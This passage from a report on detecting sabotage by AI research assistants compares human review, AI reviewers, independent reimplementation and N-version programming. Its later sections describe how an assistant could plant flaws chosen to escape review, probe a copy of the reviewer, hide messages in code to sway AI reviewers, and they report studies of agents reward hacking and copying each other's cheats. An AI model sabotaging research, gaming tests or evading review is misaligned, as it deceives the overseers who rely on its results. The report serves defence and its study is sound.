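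A second rule is to name the person responsible for each review, though naming alone may achieve little. In Godlee's trial, reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more errors than those who stayed anonymous. But Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people checked an automated system's work more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. Given the evidence on expertise, choosing someone who knows the code and the field probably matters more than naming them.

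Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for selected pieces of AI research. Those people would have to explain the design and the code's behaviour without help from an AI, and work on that piece would stop if they could not. The proposal is untested. The questioning could reveal that nobody had read the scorer, but a team that understands its code well might still overlook one bad line.

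Reviewers should read the evaluation code first, since a small flaw there can decide which method wins. Some experimental evidence suggests that file order affects whether reviewers find a bug. *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two bugs in different files of a five-file change and swapped which file came first and which last. Among 106 participants, the odds of finding one of the bugs were 64% lower when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other bug.

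The remaining rule is to compare the code with the method section. For each claim in the method, the reviewer would record which lines carry it out and what the program printed when they checked. This gives the reviewer a specific task, like the students who did best in the 1995 experiment, but the rule has not been tested directly. A lab could test it by planting the dropped-response flaw in a scorer and giving only half of the reviewers the method section and these instructions. If the instructions raised the share who found the flaw from 30% to 50%, the experiment would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It should also include sound scorers, to measure how often the extra scrutiny leads reviewers to reject good code.

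## Would review by other AI models catch sabotage?

AI models can now find most of the errors that researchers plant in papers. In July 2026, one model found 99% of the known errors in a test on economics research, whereas human reviewers for the *BMJ* had found about 30% in an earlier trial. But most of these tests use errors that resemble honest mistakes, and many show the reviewer only the paper. An AI reviewer also needs the code and execution logs to catch much of the sabotage an assistant could carry out in an experiment.

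### How researchers test an AI reviewer

Researchers measure an AI model's recall by having it review copies of real papers that contain planted errors. They measure false alarms by checking how many of its objections to the unaltered papers are wrong.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of planted errors. The researchers changed one paper's reported speed-up from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold near the start but left the original figure in the results. Another paper stated that its training and test data did not overlap. The researchers changed this to say both came from the same data, but left a correct description elsewhere. A careful reader can catch either error because two parts of the paper disagree.

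Recall depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the models quickly reached the maximum score. Litvak then made the errors harder, partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a paper's main outcome was calculated. On the final set, the best model, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst system found 30.

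A judge also has to decide whether a reviewer's comment refers to the planted error. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, so a lenient judge could give it credit for a vague remark. Litvak used a language model as the judge and checked some of its decisions by hand.

### From 30% to 99%

Between January and April 2026, a project by Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott, economists at the University of Zurich, used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating policies such as taxes and subsidies. Paying experts to check them all would have cost too much, so the economists needed to measure whether an AI model could do it.

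In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott first drew up a list of errors that a research paper might contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). For example, a paper might claim to use data from the US Census Bureau, apply a particular regression method and find a 15-point effect with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, so a reliable reviewer should catch any that is false. They then measured how many known errors 80 reviewer configurations could detect.

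In early 2025, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error, and recall fell when a paper contained more than one. Most real papers probably contain more than one. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on machine-learning papers flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, so a sabotaged paper would usually contain unintentional errors as well as the deliberate one.

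The false-alarm rate of Codex 5.6 Sol is also unknown. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision (the share of a reviewer's objections that are correct) on the older Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose a model for that test. A newer model could have higher recall partly because it raises more objections.

The models' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, verdicts with a 90% score would be right nine times in ten, and a lab could send only the uncertain cases to a person. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable for deciding when a paper could skip human review.

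They also measured recall only for the kinds of error on their list, which they expect to revise. The 99% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a reviewer would find an unlisted kind of flaw introduced by an assistant.

### Why other tests give lower figures

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They chose papers posted after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. They made three faulty copies of each paper, usually with four errors in each: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a claim about a cited work, and one of a more general kind. The errors ranged from subtle (a number that differs slightly between the abstract and the main text) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100).

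Several models were tested with two sets of instructions. The short version was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long version was 978 lines describing which checks to make. The tests also included Claude Code, which let Claude Opus 4.7 run programs and look up papers.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short instructions | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short instructions | Machine learning, long instructions |
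|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The choice of model made the largest difference. With the short instructions, GPT-5.5's detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Two small models built for reviewing papers or finding their mistakes found less than 3% of the errors. A lab therefore can't assume its own reviewer is good based on the best model's results.

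Longer instructions helped most of the models. Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any calculations when it had the short instructions, but with the long ones it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' figures and found 91% of the numerical errors.

Claude Code could look up the cited astrophysics papers but never did. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer, Skepthical, that had to fetch and read the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, whose literature the models seemed to know better. If a lab wants an AI reviewer to make a particular check, it's safer to build that check into the process than to leave it to the model.

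These results may differ from the CRED result because Zubeldia and colleagues used different fields and kinds of error, put several errors in most copies, and did not test Codex 5.6 Sol. Codex 5.6 Sol may explain much of the gap, since the best models in the CRED test in February found about 83% of errors, close to GPT-5.5's 81% on machine-learning papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors that invalidated a paper's claims, and the best model identified 39.1% of them.

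Missing information seems to be especially hard to notice. Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. In one, Litvak had removed a paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion.

The same weakness could lead a reviewer to miss the problem in the unequal tuning example. If the paper leaves out the number of runs, nothing in the text is wrong, so the reviewer has to notice the omission.

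AI reviewers have done worse on natural errors than on planted ones. In a 2025 test on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, the best model found only 21% of the errors, and 6% of its objections were correct. Models have improved considerably since then, but Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda on a more recent experiment, in which he asked several models to check four published theory papers that he knew contained errors. None of the models located a true error without substantial human guidance.

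Four papers are too few to estimate a recall rate, but errors like these may resemble sabotage more closely than planted errors do. These errors had already got past the authors and the journals' reviewers, and a saboteur would want a flaw that could do the same.

### False alarms on sound papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each reviewer on the unaltered papers and had AI judges assess its objections, using calculations to check the numerical and mathematical ones. On the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's objections were clearly false, except for the two small models. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher rates of clearly false objections, between 11.5% and 22.7%, when given the long instructions but no tools.

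Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

These percentages are shares of objections, not shares of sound papers that a reviewer wrongly flags. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. The rest were real or debatable problems in the papers. If a lab treated every valid objection as possible sabotage, it would probably have to investigate almost every paper.

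A reviewer therefore has to judge which problems could change the main result. A wrong date in a citation probably couldn't, but a mistake in the scorer could. Even a reviewer that judged this well would produce mostly false alarms if sabotage were rare.

Giving the objections to a person may not solve the problem, since people can rely too heavily on an AI model's findings. In an experiment with older models, researchers who used AI assistance to reproduce published studies were less likely to detect major errors than those who worked without it.

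### What the reviewer needs to see

Any of the papers in the astrophysics and machine-learning test could have contained flaws that no reader could find from the text alone. Luo and colleagues measured how much code and logs help by having a language model look for four kinds of flaw in studies written by two AI research systems. For each kind, they assembled 200 examples, half with the flaw and half without. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with its code and execution logs.

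| Flaw | Recall, paper alone | Recall, with code and logs | False-positive rate, paper alone | False-positive rate, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

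When given only the paper, the reviewer flagged 47% of flawed studies and 44% of sound ones, so its objections barely distinguished between them. When also given the code and logs, it flagged 78% of flawed studies and raised fewer false alarms. It improved most on studies that had used test data in training, which it could confirm by reading the code that split the data.

The code and logs helped least with false alarms about selective reporting, which stayed at about a quarter of the sound studies. A researcher may have good reasons for running an experiment many times and reporting only some of the runs. The log can show that there were twenty runs, but it may not explain why the paper reports only one.

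The reviewer in this test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and its instructions named the flaw to look for. A current model might do better, or worse if nobody told it what to look for. The researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, including all the cases of test data in training, and had altered the logs to match. A real log might contain less evidence.

Luo and colleagues also show what an investigator can learn from logs. In one experiment, they gave an AI system five candidate studies and recorded which one it chose to report. They then swapped the test scores, so that the study with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

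One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, had never chosen the study with the worst training and validation scores. After the swap, it chose that study in 49% of 200 trials. Someone reading only the final paper would see a good test score and could not know about the four rejected studies.

A different experiment by the same team suggests a way to decide which logs to read first. The team put wrong answers into 20% or 30% of the test data, so a sound method should not have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. The researchers inspected those runs and found that it had replaced the test data with its own or used only part of the original data. A lab could include a task whose highest plausible score is known among its experiments and investigate any score above that.

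### Papers that don't match their files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers, with full control over the ideas, experiments and writing. An AI reviewer given only the papers scored those by Claude Code at an average of 5.45 out of 10, almost the same as its average of 5.42 for human-written submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference.

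The researchers then gave AI reviewers the code and logs as well, and the scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code and 0.42 for OpenAI's Codex. These reviewers were also different models with different instructions, so the files may not account for the whole drop.

Two of the researchers also checked each paper against its files by hand. They found mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code, or about 44 of the 117 papers in total. Some mismatches were false reports, and others were code mismatches, such as components that the paper described but the code lacked.

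The agents used models that are now outdated, and nobody had asked them to cheat. Their papers still contained so many mismatches that a lab could not treat a single mismatch as strong evidence of sabotage. The agents also differed widely, so a lab needs to know its own assistant's usual error rate before it can tell whether a run of mismatches is unusual.

An AI reviewer can often confirm that a paper misreports its results by comparing it with the files. In a separate project, researchers had a coding agent check the numerical results in AI-written papers by reading and running the code. People who evaluated its verdicts judged 98.6% of the fabrications it reported to be real. That figure doesn't measure how many fabrications it missed.

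Mismatches between a paper and its code seem harder to find, because the reviewer has to understand both the method and the program. In a test on real mismatches, the best models found only 46.7%, though most of the mismatches they reported actually existed.

The running example shows what each kind of file adds.

| Flaw | Paper alone | With the code | With a complete execution log |
|---|---|---|---|
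| Code mismatch: dropped responses | Usually no sign of it | The line that skips them | 950 responses scored for one method, 1,000 for the other |
| Biased design: unequal tuning | Clear if the paper gives the number of runs | Clear if the package includes the tuning code | Twenty runs for one method, one for the other |
| False report: invented number | No sign of it | Clear only if someone runs the code | The program printed 80% |
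| False report: best of twenty runs | No sign of it | Possibly no sign of it | Twenty results, of which the paper gives one |

A reviewer that checks arithmetic could sometimes detect the dropped responses from the paper alone. The faulty scorer divides 800 by 950, which gives 84.21%. Accuracy on 1,000 questions must be a multiple of 0.1%, so a paper that reports 84.21% must contain a mistake. This check doesn't work if the paper rounds the figure to 84.2%.

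An execution log is useful only if it covers all the work. If the assistant tuned the new method in an earlier session and the reviewer receives only the final session's log, that log will show one run for each method. The lab should therefore record every session itself. It should also give the reviewer read-only access to the files, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that the reviewer can't change the evidence.

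### Flaws chosen to escape review

Planting errors in papers lets researchers measure what share of them a reviewer catches, but planted errors often leave traces that a saboteur could avoid. When researchers changed the speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5, they left the correct figure elsewhere in the paper. An assistant that writes the whole paper could make the abstract, results and tables agree, leaving no contradiction between them for a reviewer to find.

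A saboteur might also know how the reviewer behaves. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of possible flaws, and an assistant can secretly test 100 different flaws on a copy of it. If the chances of catching each flaw are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Litvak's test showed a mild form of this effect, as the models found far fewer errors once Litvak had seen which ones were too easy to find. A lab can make this harder by keeping the review instructions private and checking the log for such trial runs.

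The assistant could also try to influence the reviewer directly. Luo and colleagues cite a report that human researchers hid messages in their papers to get better reviews from AI models, and research showing that this can work. An assistant has many more places to put such a message, including code comments. A reviewer that works out what the program does before reading the assistant's explanation may be harder to mislead, though the tests above did not include this.

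OpenAI's developers already treat review by AI models as a defence against deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue that people can't thoroughly check all the code that AI systems now write, and that developers should not assume the systems are trustworthy. They recommend automated code review alongside other checks, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and actions.

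One reason for optimism is that a flaw is only worth planting if it changes the result. In the running example, the two methods are equally good, so a four-point gap must come from chance or from something the assistant did differently for one of them. The reviewer can therefore look for differences in how the two methods were tuned, run, scored and reported, which is a much smaller task than finding every error in the program.

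The reviewer can then test its suspicion by repairing the scorer and checking whether the gap disappears. If it does, the lab has direct evidence that the flaw mattered, even if the reviewer's confidence scores are unreliable. An AI reviewer can make many such changes with little compute, as long as it doesn't have to retrain the model each time.

This argument works best when the effect is large and the reviewer can see everything that affected it. If a flaw moves the score by only half a point, random variation between runs may hide the change. Two methods may also legitimately need different treatment, and an assistant could present a harmful difference as a necessary one. And if a flaw makes a promising method look useless, the lab may drop the project before anyone asks for a review.

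A clean review is weaker evidence than a confirmed flaw. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out, about AI checks of economic theory, that a reviewer that fails to refute a claim has not proved it, and that the reviewer will miss any error it shares with the author. Shared errors are the greatest concern when the assistant and the reviewer are copies of the same model. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93. A lab that runs several reviews should use different models, although they may still share some blind spots.

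## Would an independent reimplementation catch sabotage?

An independent reimplementation can expose a flaw that a rerun would repeat, because it is written without the original code. In the running example, it would reveal the dropped responses and the invented score, but not the unequal tuning, which is part of the written method. Many sound papers also fail this check, so a mismatch is weak evidence of sabotage until someone finds its cause.

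### Working from the description alone

The lab gives a second person or AI model the method section, the data and a list of the results to produce, but withholds the original code, the logs and the scores. Before the work starts, the lab decides how close the new scores must be to count as a match. The second party then writes and runs its own program and submits the results. If a score doesn't match, someone looks for the cause in both programs and in the method section.

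The tolerance has to allow for chance. Suppose scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of two points, and both versions report an average over five seeds. By the same calculation as for reruns, 95% of differences due to chance will be smaller than about 2.5 points. With a tolerance of 2.5 points, the dropped responses will cause a mismatch about nine times in ten, because they raise the new method's published score by 4.2 points.

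Swapping parts between the two programs is often the quickest way to find why their results differ. If the second scorer marks the original program's responses and gets 80% instead of 84.2%, one of the scorers is wrong, and checking both against the method section shows which. The next section covers this technique.

| Flaw in the example | Published scores, new method against baseline | Typical scores from a sound reimplementation | Does it expose the flaw? |
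|---|---|---|---|
| Code mismatch: dropped responses | 84.2% against 80% | 80% against 80% | Yes |
| False report: invented number | 84% against 80% | 80% against 80% | Yes |
| False report: best of twenty runs | 83.7% against 80% | 80% against 80% | The improvement disappears, but luck could explain it |
| Biased design: unequal tuning | 80% against 76% | 80% against 76% | No |

If the paper reports the best of twenty runs as a single run, the tolerance must be at least 3.9 points (1.96 × 2), so a score of 83.7% would usually pass. The reimplementation would still show that the new method averages about 80%, which matters more to the lab than whether anyone selected the best run.

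The reimplementation repeats the unequal tuning because the second party follows the instructions, giving the new method twenty tuning runs and the baseline only one. If the paper doesn't say which settings the baseline used, the second party may choose different ones and get a different baseline score, which could prompt questions. It is more reliable to also ask the second party for a robustness check with both methods tuned equally.

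An assistant that writes the method section can also make it vague. If it writes only that the researchers "measured accuracy", the second party has to guess how to handle unreadable responses. A mismatch in results would then seem to come from an ordinary omission, even if the assistant had left the detail out on purpose.

### How often reimplementations succeed

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest attempt at independent reimplementation in machine learning, which was mostly the work of one person. Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He left out papers by people he knew well and any paper whose code he had seen before he had reproduced it. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers (63.5%).

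His standard was fairly generous. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For a very large speed-up, he only had to reach the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speed-up would confirm a claim of 700-fold. As a last resort, he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. That margin would be far too loose for the running example, where a four-point difference decides which method wins.

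Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. Ten were statistically linked to success, including whether the paper gave its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and whether the authors answered his questions. Readability had the strongest link. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had implemented the whole method. Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a detectable difference.

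Each of the 93 failures may have occurred because the paper left out a necessary detail, its results were wrong, or Raff made a mistake. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers test claims from conference papers, offers many more examples but no comparable success rate, because participants choose their papers and can work from the authors' code.

Missing details matter especially in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that different public implementations of the same algorithm could get very different scores. They also ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that the groups seemed to come from different algorithms.

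Two years later, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues examined why an algorithm called PPO outperformed an older one, TRPO. Most of the advantage came from small choices in the code, such as how it rescaled rewards, rather than the change PPO's creators had presented as their main idea. Someone who implemented only that idea would have got a lower score and might have suspected the original paper, even though its authors had reported what their program did.

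Analysts can also disagree when no details are missing and no one has made a mistake. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but defensible choices, such as which other player characteristics to account for. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

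That experiment did not specify the analysis, whereas a good method section does. But almost every method section leaves some choices to the reader, and each choice can change the result. A tolerance based only on random seeds will therefore be too narrow to include some honest work.

Raff's results show roughly how weak a mismatch is as evidence of sabotage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 studies contain sabotage and a reimplementation fails to match 18 of them. If it also fails to match 36.5% of the 980 sound studies, it will produce about 358 false alarms, and only about one mismatch in 21 will involve sabotage. A lab reimplementing its own assistant's work should get fewer false alarms than Raff did, because it can ask for missing details and compare the two programs once the results are in.

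### What AI agents can reimplement

Few labs could pay people to rewrite every experiment, so this check would be more practical if AI agents could do it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, from scratch. The work was divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks with help from the papers' authors. The best agent tested, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. None of the models outperformed the machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the papers.

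The 21% is an average of partial credit, so it does not mean that the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. It is also far out of date. Anthropic now reports that its models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, and reimplementing a clearly written paper is a similar task.

Some benchmarks are less relevant to this task than their names suggest. A lighter version of PaperBench, described in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), grades the agent's code without running it or checking its results, so an agent could do well without showing that a paper's scores were right. *NatureBench* (2026) lists several newer tests of related skills. For example, AutoExperiment requires agents to recover a paper's experiments with parts of the code missing, and FIRE-Bench requires them to rediscover a known finding from a broad question. Neither directly measures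 how often an agent would reproduce a sound paper's results and fail to reproduce those of a sabotaged one.

A lab could measure how well reimplementation catches sabotage by taking experiments it trusts, planting a flaw in half of them and having an agent reimplement them all. The unaltered half would show how often the agent or the experiment's description causes a mismatch. Without that figure, the lab can't tell whether a mismatch is unusual.

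### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

A reimplementation also misses a mistake if the second party makes the same one, because the results will agree. Engineers have worried about this for decades. Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, in which several independently written programs do the same job and the system follows the majority. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much.

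The technique works best if the programs fail independently. Suppose two programs are each wrong on 1 input in 100. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 input in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). If they contain the same mistake, both will be wrong on 1 input in 100 and will always agree, so comparing them will not reveal it.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and spent an average of about 48 hours on reading, design and debugging. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter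 out a shared mistake.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 student programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs.

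The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault the researchers examined affected programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software also shared several faults with others.

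Even so, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so comparing all of them would have shown a disagreement whenever one was wrong. A lab with only one extra version has much less protection.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students argued that the experiment was a small class project with too little testing and no rigorous development method. They said their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, had found very few identical faults.

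Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and the critics had not published the failure data needed to check. A later study led by NASA tested independence on 20 programs developed with a method close to the one the critics preferred, and it also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, helped analyse the data.

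This answers the main objection, though all of these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Extra versions still helped in Knight and Leveson's data, where the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three, about 17 times lower.

The critics' specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programmers had less room to differ. Similarly, a very detailed method section in a research paper prevents accidental mismatches but also leads the second party to repeat any questionable choices it contains. The description should specify exactly what the experiment measures and leave the second party to decide how to program it.

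### The same experiment with AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
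| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | About 127 | About 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI agents' programs were more reliable, but they also shared mistakes. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Among the programs that failed at least once, 158 pairs came from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

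Groups of three still did better than single programs. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, nearly as many as the worst group, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because of the same mistake.

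*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a broader test, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 competition-style problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain.

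Nogueira and colleagues also asked the models for unconventional solutions, but this barely changed how often programs failed together. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the model helped most. A lab that asks its usual assistant to "try a different approach" should therefore not expect an independent check. Many of the 12 models were small or old, but the stronger ones also tended to repeat their own mistakes.

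These experiments measured honest mistakes, which matter less for most sabotage because an honest second programmer has no reason to drop 50 responses from only one method. The risk is greater if a saboteur chooses a flaw that many programmers would introduce anyway. If a third of programmers would misread a formula in the same way, a second version will repeat that misreading about a third of the time, and the matching results will make the misreading look correct.

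### Shared mistakes between models

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

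This agreement may partly arise because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. After the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and seven on the second. Using another company's model therefore removes only some of the shared mistakes.

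A lab might do better by measuring how different two models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. The paper then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, and subtracted the agreement expected by chance.

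This excess agreement was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar ones, but still above chance. When pairs were compared only by the meaning of the models' answers, the excess was almost the same for similar and dissimilar pairs. The compression measure was fairly weakly linked to shared errors overall, and nobody has shown that it predicts shared mistakes in research code.

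A majority vote can overrule a model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

A lab looking for sabotage should therefore investigate disagreements rather than accept the majority's result. If four reimplementations match the paper and a fifth does not, the fifth may have exposed the flaw. It may also just contain a bug, so investigating disagreements finds more flaws but also causes more false alarms.

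### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Reimplementations can also lose their independence when one agent sees another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

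When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Those figures come from one OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

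Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before anyone had accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for one marked as accepted.

In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded their answers, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

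A reimplementing agent that believes its job is to match the paper may cheat to do so, which is a good reason to withhold the published score. If the paper falsely reports 84.2% and sound code gets 80%, the agent can match the paper only by doing something wrong. That could put it in a similar position to the agents Vaid tested, which were given faulty tests to pass. Vaid found that telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests made 30 of 68 cheat, even though they had seen no one else do it. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and passing a faulty test is not the same as sabotaging research.

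### Choosing who writes the second version

An independent reimplementation requires at least a fresh agent with no access to the original work. When Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This supports giving the new agent a description but not the conversation, code or shared memory.

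A fresh copy of the same model is still a weak choice for the reimplementation. It tends to repeat the original's mistakes, and if the model tends to undermine certain research, the copy probably does too. Anthropic's hidden limits of June 2026, for example, could have weakened a second copy of Fable 5 in the same way as the first.

Another developer's model would not have been subject to those limits, and it shares somewhat fewer honest mistakes with the first model. It is probably the best choice for routine checks if it can do the work. A weaker model may make so many errors of its own that the lab stops investigating mismatches.

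Human programmers are the most expensive option, and the 1986 experiment shows that they also make the same mistakes as each other. They are worth the cost when a result will decide what a lab does next, especially if they know the field and can question the design. Even when an AI agent does the programming, a person should check the description before giving it to the agent, since a flaw in it will affect both versions.

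The lab should also tell the agent that a careful result counts as success whether or not it matches the original, and ask it to report anything unclear in the description instead of guessing. From each report, the lab learns of a choice that the original assistant made without telling anyone.

Labs should reimplement some failed experiments as well as successful ones, since sabotage can also make a good method look bad. If a promising method scored only 76%, an independent reimplementation that scored 84% could keep the lab from abandoning it, even if nobody learned why the first implementation had failed.

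## Would differential testing catch sabotage?

Differential testing would catch the dropped responses in the running example almost immediately, because a second scorer given the same 1,000 responses would produce different results for 50 of them. It would not catch the unequal tuning, since two correct programs would carry out the same unfair plan. A related test, in which the lab knows the right answer beforehand, can catch that flaw too.

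### The oracle problem

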